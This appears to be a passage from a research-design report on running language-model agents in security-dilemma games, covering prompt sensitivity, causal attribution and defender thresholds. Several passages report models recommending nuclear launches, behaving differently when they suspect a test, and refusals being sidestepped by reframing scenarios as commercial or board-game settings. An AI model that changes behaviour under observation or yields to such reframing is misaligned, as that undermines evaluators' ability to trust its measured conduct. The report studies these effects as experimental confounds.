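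The drop in wars when agents could send public messages also cannot be a response to what the other side's messages said. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards, yet nearly all wars began in the first. Wars in the first period fell from 51 in the baseline to 33 with messages, which accounts for the whole reduction. Agents were therefore responding to the prompt rather than to anything the other agent did. They may have expected messages to help later, or the mention of a message channel may have made the game sound more cooperative.

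The models also responded differently to messages, which changed the war rate by −5, −40, −45 and 0 points for the four models in the table. Chupilkin's regression gives an average of −22.5 with a standard error of 5.8, which is convincing for these four models. To generalise to other models, we have to treat the four effects as a sample. The standard error is then 11.6 and the p-value is about 0.15, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a fifth model would respond.

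Every model should play in every cell. If Sonnet played only the security seekers and GPT-5 only the expansionists, the results would show a large difference between "types" even if both had the same payoffs, because the models themselves behave differently.

### Scripted partners and assigned attitudes

Other researchers have scripted one of the players, usually in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They tend to call the scripted player the opponent, but in this report's terms it is the defender.

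*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) had three models play 100-round games against partners that cooperated with a fixed probability, which varied across games between 0 and 1. The partners' posture was therefore graded and did not depend on the model's moves, as the conflict experiment requires. The models were not assigned a type, so the study fills only the row for the unassigned opponent.

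Another reason to use fixed strategies, given in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), is that every model then faces the same behaviour. A defender that can strike first is no harder to program. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares its language-model agents with a baseline of rule-based agents that attack a chosen target with a set probability.

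Models seem to respond to such scripts. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Mukul Singh (2025) tested models against 240 standard strategies and found that they responded within a few rounds when a partner switched strategy. This suggests that an opponent could learn the defender's posture from experience, although stating the posture in the prompt is simpler.

Willis, Du and colleagues came closest to crossing both factors in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 of each, and played the strategies against one another. The table shows the share of rounds in which the ChatGPT-4o agent defected, calculated from their cooperation rates.

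| Agent's attitude | Cooperative partner | Aggressive partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.00 | 0.63 | +0.63 |
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.58 | +0.57 |
| Aggressive | 0.74 | 0.70 | −0.04 |

The difference changes sign as the spiral and deterrence models predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies showed the same small drop, from 0.85 to 0.79. But this is not evidence for the two models, because all the agents had identical payoffs and differed only in how the researchers had told them to behave. An agent told to be aggressive defects because it was instructed to, as a scripted agent does. The partners also had no fixed posture, because they reacted to the agent's moves.

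Deterrence is not the most likely explanation for the small drop either. Willis and colleagues note that some of Claude's aggressive strategies try cooperating after several rounds of mutual defection. Such a strategy cooperates more with an aggressive partner because the two get stuck in mutual defection more often.

The neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either could not tell the two attitudes apart or were inclined to cooperate unless told otherwise. A model asked to act as a neutral defender may therefore behave like a conciliatory one.

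Descriptions can also have too little effect. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models failed to reflect the backgrounds and personal preferences of the players they were simulating. If newer models have the same weakness, an opponent given a page of history about its fear of invasion may play just like one given a history of conquest. The manipulation checks would reveal this before the main experiment.

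*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) partly fills one cell, but with the roles reversed. GPT-4 agents played a version of the board game Diplomacy against agents designed to exploit them. The exploiters resemble expansionists and the GPT-4 agents resemble conciliatory defenders, although nobody had fixed the GPT-4 agents' posture. The study had no firm defender for comparison.

### How much small changes to a prompt matter

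In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter wanted to show that users without technical skill can make models less escalatory. They reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B. One version of the prompt asked the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. The request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

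A request for thoughts about balancing objectives and risk lowered the score by 28%, while a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8%. Reducing the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, from 1.0 to 0.01 lowered it by 48%. These percentages are rough, since they come from ten simulations per treatment and a single model. But they are large enough that a few extra words in one cell could outweigh the effect of posture, and the temperature must be the same in every cell.

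Even the language of the prompt can change a model's recommendation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose rival could not retaliate. When the two countries were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs in every scenario and language.

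The experiment is also a useful template. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance and let the model choose only in the tenth. The model has a history to respond to but can't affect how the other side behaved, and each run takes a single request. In the conflict experiment, the fixed rounds could show either a firm or a conciliatory defender. Touchent's original scenario is closer to the manipulation check with an undefended prize than to any of the four cells.

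Larger benchmarks show that a model's answer can change when the same prompt is repeated. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put each prompt to eight models five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts about escalation. The share ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, let models answer in their own words and found far more inconsistency than a change of wording alone would produce. Answers were more consistent when the prompt asked for a response to a specific incident, perhaps because such prompts left fewer reasonable options. This favours a game with one clearly defined decision.

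The next table sets these studies against the factorial design.

| Study | Opponent's aims | Defender's posture | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* | greedy and insecure for all | free | none |
| Payne | varied with the scenario | free | none; no concessions at all |
| Rivera and colleagues | different objectives for each nation | free | none |
| Elbaum and Panter | as in Rivera and colleagues | free | none |
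| *Nicer Than Humans* | unassigned | scripted, in degrees | unassigned opponent only |
| Willis and colleagues | same payoffs, different attitudes | reactive strategies | all four in appearance, none by aims |
| *Human vs. Machine* | player backgrounds, with little effect | free | none |
| *Welfare Diplomacy* | exploitative | free, but yielding in practice | roughly expansionist and conciliatory |
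| Touchent | told to win | one fixed history | none; resembles a manipulation check |
| Jensen and colleagues | varied with the country | not a factor | none |

The models in these studies range from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since appeared, and the rates may not hold for them. The problems with prompts are more likely to last, but they too need checking with each new model.

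### Writing the types and postures

As with any written role, the prompt should state what each outcome is worth and avoid words such as "aggressive", "fearful" and "expansionist". For the invented game, one sentence with two numbers is enough:

- **Security-seeking:** "Taking the other side's territory is worth 0 points to you, and being struck first costs you 10."
- **Expansionist:** "Taking the other side's territory is worth 5 points to you, and being struck first costs you 1."

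Both prompts add that an attack that meets resistance costs 2 points. The posture can also be a single sentence with two numbers:

- **Conciliatory:** "This defender resisted 20 of its last 100 attackers, and struck first in 2 of the 100 encounters in which the other side waited."
- **Firm:** "This defender resisted 80 of its last 100 attackers, and struck first in 30 of the 100 encounters in which the other side waited."

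These sentences match in length and tone, unlike typical prose descriptions, which might give a firm defender a paragraph about troops and warnings but a conciliatory one only a line about goodwill. The extra drama alone could change the model's choice.

Chupilkin ranked the outcomes instead of assigning them numbers, because numbers might encourage models to do arithmetic. The invented game needs numbers, because the best choice can change while the ranking stays the same. A security seeker ranks a first strike by the defender as the worst outcome whether it would lose 3 points or 10. Against a firm defender, it expects −1.6 from attacking. It expects −0.9 from waiting if the strike would take 3 points and −3 if it would take 10, so it should wait in the first case and attack in the second.

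If outcomes are given as numbers, the experiment may only test whether a model can calculate an expected value. It helps to have a second version that describes outcomes in words, such as losing a border post or losing the capital. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) does something similar in a Prisoner's Dilemma about autonomous weapons, with outcomes that include military parity, moral costs, prestige and the risk of accidents. The story is realistic, but we can't tell how much weight a model gives to each factor, so a verbal version should attach only one gain or loss to each outcome.

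Real country names bring in even more associations. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. In a sample of responses advising China, 25% mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Invented names are safer, but they may also have connotations, so each name should appear equally often in every role and every cell.

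### A plan for the runs

A medium-sized version of the experiment could use four models and 20 scenarios, with five runs of each scenario in each of the four cells. That makes 1,600 decisions in total, or 100 per model in each cell. If posture effects vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.20, a model's average posture effect would have a standard error of about 0.08. Effects of ±0.30 would then be nearly four standard errors from zero.

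The procedure is as follows:

- Write each scenario as a template with gaps for the payoffs, the defender's record and the names. Use the same 20 templates in every cell, including some with different wording or a different story.
- Start each run with an empty conversation, the same temperature and the same instructions about reasoning.
- Put the options in random order. In Jensen and colleagues' two-option questions about arms control, Llama chose whichever option came second 65% of the time.
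- Run the manipulation checks separately for each model, using the same wording as in the main experiment.
- In the pilot, add "none of the above" as an option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses when Jensen and colleagues offered it, often because they wanted to combine options or attach conditions.
- Record refusals separately instead of counting them as decisions to wait.
- Analyse each model on its own before averaging, with the scenario as the unit. Jensen and colleagues likewise gave every scenario equal weight.

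A model's refusals can depend on how the scenario is framed. When Willis and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for an aggressive strategy, it often refused if the scenario was about academic researchers sharing findings, but it stopped refusing when they changed the setting to commercial engineering. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a board game because several models would not answer a direct question about a strike. If a model refuses more often when the defender is firm, counting refusals as peaceful choices would make firmness look like it deters attacks.

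### How a prompt can produce a false result

**The prompt reveals the hypothesis.** A model that has read about the security dilemma may know how a frightened state is supposed to respond to threats. In one of Payne's games, Claude described the crisis as "a classic security dilemma spiral". An opponent could therefore produce the predicted crossover by acting out the theory, without weighing its payoffs.

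The experimenter can check whether a model is following the familiar story instead of the payoffs by including cells where the two imply different choices. A security seeker that loses only 3 points from a first strike should wait against a firm defender, but in the familiar story it attacks. If conquest is worth 20 points, an expansionist should attack a firm defender, because its expected payoff is 2.4 from attacking and −0.3 from waiting. In the familiar story, it backs down. A model that follows the story in these cells has probably been following it in the others. The experimenter can also show a single prompt to a separate copy of the model and ask it what the study is about.

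**A change in one detail leads the model to infer others.** A model may assume that a firm defender is richer, better armed or better governed than a conciliatory one. The prompt should state that both have equal forces, and the manipulation check on the postures will show whether the model treats them as equal. Even a single adjective can affect the model's behavior. Payne's prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of turns. Payne calls Gemini "the Madman", but the description in the prompt may have led it to act that way.

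**The model recognises a test.** Willis and colleagues disguised their Prisoner's Dilemma as everyday situations, such as a trade negotiation, but the models still seemed to recognise the structure and apply strategies from game theory. If recognition has the same effect in every cell, the results apply less well to real deployments, but the comparison between cells still holds. The comparison could be biased if some cells look more like tests than others.

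Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 40% of runs with a firm defender but only 10% with a conciliatory one. The invented conflict rates then become:

| Opponent type | Conciliatory defender | Firm defender | Posture effect | True posture effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | 0.18 | 0.30 | +0.12 | +0.30 |
| Expansionist | 0.63 | 0.24 | −0.39 | −0.30 |

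Spirals seem rarer than they are, and deterrence seems to work better than it does. Running a plainly labelled game alongside a disguised one can help detect this bias. If the effects of posture differ between the two versions, neither result is safe to generalise.

**The analyst treats stated reasoning as proof of motive.** Chupilkin asked agents to explain each choice but warned that the explanations are generated text and don't give direct access to a mental state. Some explanations are also consistent with more than one motive. GPT-5 defended attacking on the grounds that it gives the best outcome if the others are peaceful and avoids the worst if they aren't, which fits greed and fear equally well.

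Counting the agents' explanations can also mislead, because longer games produce more of them. In Chupilkin's baseline games, about half of the explanations involved reasoning about cooperation, even though 65% of the games ended in war. A peaceful game produced 20 explanations, while a game that ended in war in the first period produced only two. The 28 peaceful games therefore supplied about 84% of all explanations, and Sonnet alone supplied 60%.

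An agent's explanation can also contradict the state of the game. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, a GPT-4 agent playing England praised the other powers, including Germany, for upholding non-aggression pacts after Germany had captured one of England's home territories. A model that misreads events this badly may also misread the defender's posture, so the experimenter should ask it what the defender has done and log the answer.

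Asking for reasoning can change the decision. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, its launch rate rose from 40% to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to think and write all analysis in English. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. In the original English runs, without either instruction, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent points out that the model produces the reasoning and the decision together, so this difference does not show that one caused the other.

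A better test of motive is to change the payoffs and see whether the opponent's choice changes. If a security seeker attacks a firm defender, the experimenter can lower the penalty for being struck first from 10 points to 1 and leave everything else the same. Waiting is then the better choice, so an opponent that still attacks was probably not acting out of fear, even if it often mentioned the danger.

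## From the results to a diagnosis

The main experiment measures the effect of posture against each of the two types of opponent. Each effect can be positive, negative or too close to zero to determine its sign. Only one combination of results supports both models. The other combinations may mean that a model is wrong, but they can also result from too few runs or from a fault in the game, the opponents or the postures.

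### What each pattern permits

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Rival explanations | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmness provokes the security seeker and deters the expansionist | Both failures occur in this game with these agents | The opponents acted out familiar roles | Cells in which the role and the payoffs imply different choices |
| Firmness provokes the security seeker, with no clear effect on the expansionist | Spiral failures occur; deterrence failures remain an open question | Conquest pays too much or too little for posture to matter; the expansionist also fears attack; the firm defender hardly resists more; too few runs | The expansionist's own conflict rates, then the check with a threat and no prize, then more runs |
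| Firmness deters the expansionist, with no clear effect on the security seeker | Deterrence failures occur; spiral failures remain an open question | A first strike costs too little; the opponent never learned to fear one; the firm defender makes no real threat; too few runs | The check with a threat and no prize, the opponent's estimate of the danger, then more runs |
| Firmness reduces attacks by both | Firmness is safer here, and there are no net spiral failures | The security seeker gains from conquest; the firm defender's resistance outweighs its threat | The check with an undefended prize, then a defender that threatens but yields |
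| Conciliation reduces attacks by both | Conciliation is safer here, and there are no net deterrence failures | The expansionist acts mainly out of fear; the firm defender threatens but hardly resists | The check with a threat and no prize, then a defender that resists but doesn't threaten |
| No clear effect on either | Nothing yet, unless an equivalence test rules out effects large enough to matter | The opponents can't see the posture; the rates are near 0 or 1; the postures are too alike; too few runs | The opponents' estimates of resistance and first strikes, then more runs |

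Different faults can produce the same conflict rates. Suppose the expansionist attacks nearly every defender, whether firm or conciliatory. Conquest may be worth too much, as it is when G is 20 instead of 5. Or the opponent may be insecure as well as greedy, and attack both defenders because it fears a first strike. In the check with a threat and no prize, an opponent that is only greedy waits, while one that is also insecure attacks. The experimenter should lower G if the opponent waits and L if it attacks.

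A weak posture can be just as misleading. Suppose the firm defender resists 80% of attacks but strikes first with probability 0.05 instead of 0.3. For a security seeker, attacking is then worse than waiting by 0.2 against a conciliatory defender and by 1.1 against a firm one. A security seeker that sometimes picks the worse option will therefore attack firm defenders less often, and firmness will look better against both types.

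The table leaves out three patterns that neither model predicts. Firmness may calm security seekers with no clear effect on expansionists, provoke expansionists with no clear effect on security seekers, or calm security seekers and provoke expansionists. Swapping the labels of the two types would turn each of the table's first three rows into one of these patterns, so the first check is whether the code has swapped them.

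### The share of conflicts that posture explains

A posture effect measured across many runs does not by itself diagnose a particular conflict. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the distinction with a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had done so in their own cases. The court thought the first point arguable only for the highest dose, and it found no proof of the second in the two cases it examined closely.

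The second question is harder because it involves no unknown event. We know that the patient took the drug and became ill, but not how the two are related. Similarly, we may know that a defender was firm and that a security seeker attacked it, but not whether the attack would have happened anyway.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use the term *probability of necessity* for the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both did occur. If the experimenter assigns the cause at random and the cause never prevents the outcome, this probability equals

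(rate with the cause − rate without it) / rate with the cause

For security seekers, the supposed cause is firmness, and the share is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. For expansionists, the supposed cause is conciliation, and the share is 0.30/0.70, or 43%.

*Monotonicity* is the condition that the cause never prevents the outcome. Suppose that, out of 100 starting positions, a security seeker would attack a conciliatory defender in 20 and a firm one in 50. Under monotonicity, the 20 positions are all among the 50, so firmness caused the other 30 attacks, or 60% of the attacks on firm defenders. If the two sets don't overlap at all, firmness prevented attacks in 20 positions and caused them in 50 others. The conflict rates would be the same, but firmness would have caused every attack on a firm defender. Without monotonicity, 60% is therefore a lower bound, and the upper bound is 100%.

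For expansionists, the bounds are 43% and 86%. They attack in 70 of the 100 positions when the defender is conciliatory and in 40 when it is firm. At least 10 positions must therefore be attacked under both postures, so conciliation could have caused at most 60 of the 70 attacks.

American courts have often treated a doubling of risk as proof that a cause was more likely than not responsible, because at least 50% of cases are then attributable to that cause. Firmness meets this standard because it multiplies the security seeker's conflict rate by 2.5. Conciliation raises the expansionist's conflict rate by the same 30 percentage points but does not meet the standard, because it multiplies that rate by only 1.75.

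Monotonicity isn't guaranteed, because firmness raises both resistance and threat. In the invented game, a firm posture makes attacking more attractive to an opponent with no greed only if L is above about 4.3. If some scenarios make a first strike sound less damaging than that, firmness could prevent a few attacks by security seekers while causing many others.

Separate rates for each scenario can narrow the range. Suppose half the runs use a crowded map, where security seekers attack 5% of conciliatory defenders and 80% of firm ones. The other half use a roomy map, where they attack 35% and 20%. The averages are still 20% and 50%. But on the crowded map, firmness must have caused at least 75 of every 80 attacks on firm defenders. This raises the lower bound on the share of such attacks caused by firmness across both maps from 60% to 75%.

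An average effect can even have the wrong sign for this purpose. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example in which a treatment lowers the overall rate of an outcome from 45% to 25%, yet caused at least 60% of the cases among those who received it. This is possible because the treatment helps one subgroup a great deal and harms the other.

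When the opponents are programs, the experimenter can sometimes observe both outcomes directly. If an opponent's choice depends only on the saved position and the defender's posture, as it should for a frozen learner that never acts at random, playing the position once under each posture shows whether firmness changed that choice. The number of pairs in which the opponent attacks only the conciliatory defender shows how often monotonicity fails. If the opponent's choices are partly random, one pair is not enough, but repeated runs under each posture give attack rates for each position, which narrow the bounds.

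Diagnosis is harder still outside the laboratory, where nobody knows the opponent's type. Suppose the two types are equally common and an unknown opponent attacks a firm defender. The probability that it is a security seeker is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.40), or 56%. Firmness caused 60% of attacks by security seekers and, under monotonicity, none of those by expansionists, so the probability that this conflict is a spiral failure is 0.56 × 0.60, or one third. An attack on a conciliatory defender also has a one-third probability of being a deterrence failure. So even if both effects are known exactly, a given conflict in this population would probably have happened under either posture.

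### How sure a defender must be to choose firmness

Let p be the probability that the opponent is an expansionist, a the security seeker's posture effect, and b the size of the expansionist's. Choosing firmness over conciliation changes the expected conflict rate by

(1 − p)a − pb

This is negative, so firmness lowers expected conflict, when

p > a / (a + b)

With both effects at 0.30, the threshold is 0.5. The formula has the same form as a threshold model from medicine for when a doctor should treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Here, b corresponds to B and a to H.

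| Security seeker's effect (a) | Size of expansionist's effect (b) | Choose firmness if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The threshold is an estimate, and with 50 runs per cell its standard error in the running example is about 0.11, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.71. A defender that thinks its opponent is 60% likely to be an expansionist can't learn much from such an experiment, because 0.6 falls inside that interval.

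The threshold also depends on what counts as harm and how it is weighted. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient dreads a treatment's side effects relative to the disease. If an attack by an expansionist harms the defender twice as much as one by a security seeker, b counts double and the threshold falls to one third. If instead the defender's own first strikes are also counted as conflict, the effects become +0.43 and −0.13, and the threshold rises to more than three quarters.

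Choosing immediately may not be the best option. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, one for testing the patient and one for treating without a test. Suppose a defender can first observe a signal that identifies the opponent's type correctly 80% of the time, such as whether the opponent seizes a minor outpost that nobody is guarding. The expected conflict rates are:

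- 0.20 + 0.50p under conciliation;
- 0.50 − 0.10p under firmness;
- 0.26 + 0.20p if the defender follows the signal.

Following the signal is best when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. At p = 0.5, it lowers the conflict rate from 0.45 to 0.36. If the test adds 3 percentage points of conflict, the range shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.7. A defender that can resist without threatening may not need to know the opponent's type, since in the invented game that posture avoids conflict with both types.

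### Letting the defender choose

When the experiment assigns the defender's posture, a spiral failure can't show that the defender mistook a security seeker for an expansionist, because the defender didn't choose that posture. Yet misjudgement is central to both models in Van Evera's handout on MIT OpenCourseWare.

A second stage can test this part. Each defender receives evidence about its opponent, reports how likely the opponent is to be an expansionist, and states which posture it would choose. The experimenter then randomly decides whether the defender gets its own choice or an assigned posture. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, used this design with 3,023 American adults to study how partisan television programmes affect the people who would choose to watch them. An experiment that only assigns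 programmes cannot show this.

Assigned postures supply the missing comparison. Suppose 40% of defenders facing security seekers choose firmness when free, and their opponents attack in 60% of runs. The other 60% choose conciliation, and their opponents attack in 15%. When the experimenter assigns conciliation to everyone, security seekers attack in 20% of runs. If x is the conflict rate that the firm choosers would have had under conciliation, then

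0.4x + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.20

so x is 0.275. Firmness raised these defenders' conflict rate from 0.275 to 0.60 and, under monotonicity, caused 54% of the attacks on them. Simply comparing defenders that chose firmness with defenders that chose conciliation would give 75%, because the firm ones were already in more dangerous situations.

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how large such a correction can be. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it, so the drug seems to account for only 12.5% of deaths among users. But when patients chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users died, as did 28 of every 1,000 non-users. Together, the two sets of figures imply that dying patients avoided the drug and that it caused every death among those who chose it.

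The calculation assumes that a posture has the same effect whether or not the defender chose it. Having a script carry out the posture in both cases makes this more plausible. With a third, neutral posture, the data no longer determine the effects exactly without further assumptions about how stated and actual choices differ. Knox and colleagues therefore derive bounds for designs with more than two options.

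Letting defenders choose their own posture can also leave a cell empty. Payne's models never chose a concession, so a pilot should check that at least some defenders choose conciliation.

A diagnosis of an attack in the free-choice runs then has four parts. "Above" and "below" refer to the threshold for choosing firmness.

| True type | Reported chance of an expansionist | Choice | Estimated rate under the other posture | Diagnosis |
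|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | above | firm | lower | spiral failure through misjudgement |
| Security-seeking | below | firm | lower | spiral failure despite a correct judgement |
| Expansionist | below | conciliatory | lower | deterrence failure through misjudgement |
| Expansionist | above | conciliatory | lower | deterrence failure despite a correct judgement |
| Either | any | either | no lower | neither failure |

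The fourth column is an estimate for similar runs, so the diagnosis of a single run is only probable. In the example above, about 54 of every 100 attacks on the firm choosers would be spiral failures.

A wrong belief may still be reasonable. If the types are equally common and the 80% signal points to an expansionist, the defender should report 0.8, and it will be wrong about one opponent in five. To separate bad luck from bad judgement, the experimenter should compare each report with the probability that the evidence supports.

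Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, found a misjudgement that resembles the one in the spiral model. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against fixed strategies and saw only the ten most recent rounds. As mutual defections accumulated against tit-for-tat, the model increasingly mistook it for a strategy that always defects, and kept retaliating when cooperation would have scored higher. It misidentified tit-for-tat in almost half of the rounds. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. Some of the errors were excusable, because ten rounds of mutual defection look the same with either strategy.

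The same model rarely recognised a partner that played at random, but usually made the best choice against it anyway. The diagnosis in the table therefore depends on whether a belief is on the wrong side of the threshold, not on whether it is accurate.

A model may not act on the beliefs it reports. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three small models play five games, including simplified poker. After each action, they used a separate request, which didn't show the action, to ask the model what it believed about the opponent's hidden state. Where actions responded to the state of the game at all, they matched the stated belief 19 and 17 percentage points more often than chance for two models, and 4 points less often for the third. Kingston and colleagues point out that a mismatch doesn't show whether the model ignored its stated belief or followed a different,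 unstated one. The second and fourth rows of the table have the same ambiguity.

Reasoning before acting may help agents act on their beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a measure of the mismatch between actions and beliefs decoded from the model's internals fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after reasoning. Telling a model what to believe is less promising. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) reports that imposed beliefs tended to make agents less consistent in a game about trust. Varying the evidence a defender sees and letting it form its own belief is therefore better.

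Payne's models assessed the opponent and forecast its next move before choosing, which records the belief in advance but may influence the choice. Kingston and colleagues' separate request avoids that influence, but the model may never have considered the question when it acted. Asking before the choice in half of the runs and after it in the other half would show whether the order matters.

Defenders should also report how likely they think an attack is under each posture. According to Van Evera, one explanation for spirals is that states underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is. A defender that makes this mistake could correctly identify a security seeker and still choose firmness, because it doesn't realise that its threats are frightening.

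### Other games, models and types

A crossover in one game shows that both failures can happen, but not how often they happen elsewhere. Even with the same payoffs and level of mistrust, the order of moves can change the outcome. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's security dilemma, suppose g is 0.5, l is 1, and each player has a 40% chance of being bad. If both players move at the same time, normal players always fight. If they take turns, and the second player misreads 10% of dovish moves, a normal first player opens peacefully and a normal second player copies what it sees.

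Models can also reverse their behaviour between settings. In Payne's crises, Claude won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 did much better with a deadline than without. A model's conflict rate in open-ended games may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour under a deadline.

Confirming a prediction is better evidence that a result will carry over to other games than repeating the same game. One prediction is that lowering L from 10 to 3 will end the security seeker's attacks on firm defenders. If it does, and a second game with different rules also produces the results its payoffs imply, we have some reason to expect that a third game will too.

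Real opponents will seldom match either type exactly, and averaging the results for the two types does not predict how an intermediate opponent behaves. An opponent halfway between them has a G of 2.5 and an L of 5.5. Against a conciliatory defender, it expects 1.6 from attacking and −0.11 from waiting, so it attacks. Against a firm defender, it expects −1.1 from attacking and −1.65 from waiting, so it attacks then too. Averaging the two types' conflict rates would give one half under each posture, but this opponent always attacks. Running a few intermediate values of G and L would show where each posture stops preventing attacks.

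A population may also include insecure greedy opponents, which attack whatever the defender's posture. They raise the conflict rate but don't affect which posture is better, so p should be the share of expansionists among the opponents that respond to posture. If 20% of opponents are expansionists, 10% are security seekers and 70% are insecure greedy, p is two thirds and firmness is the better choice, although it lowers the overall conflict rate by only 3 percentage points.
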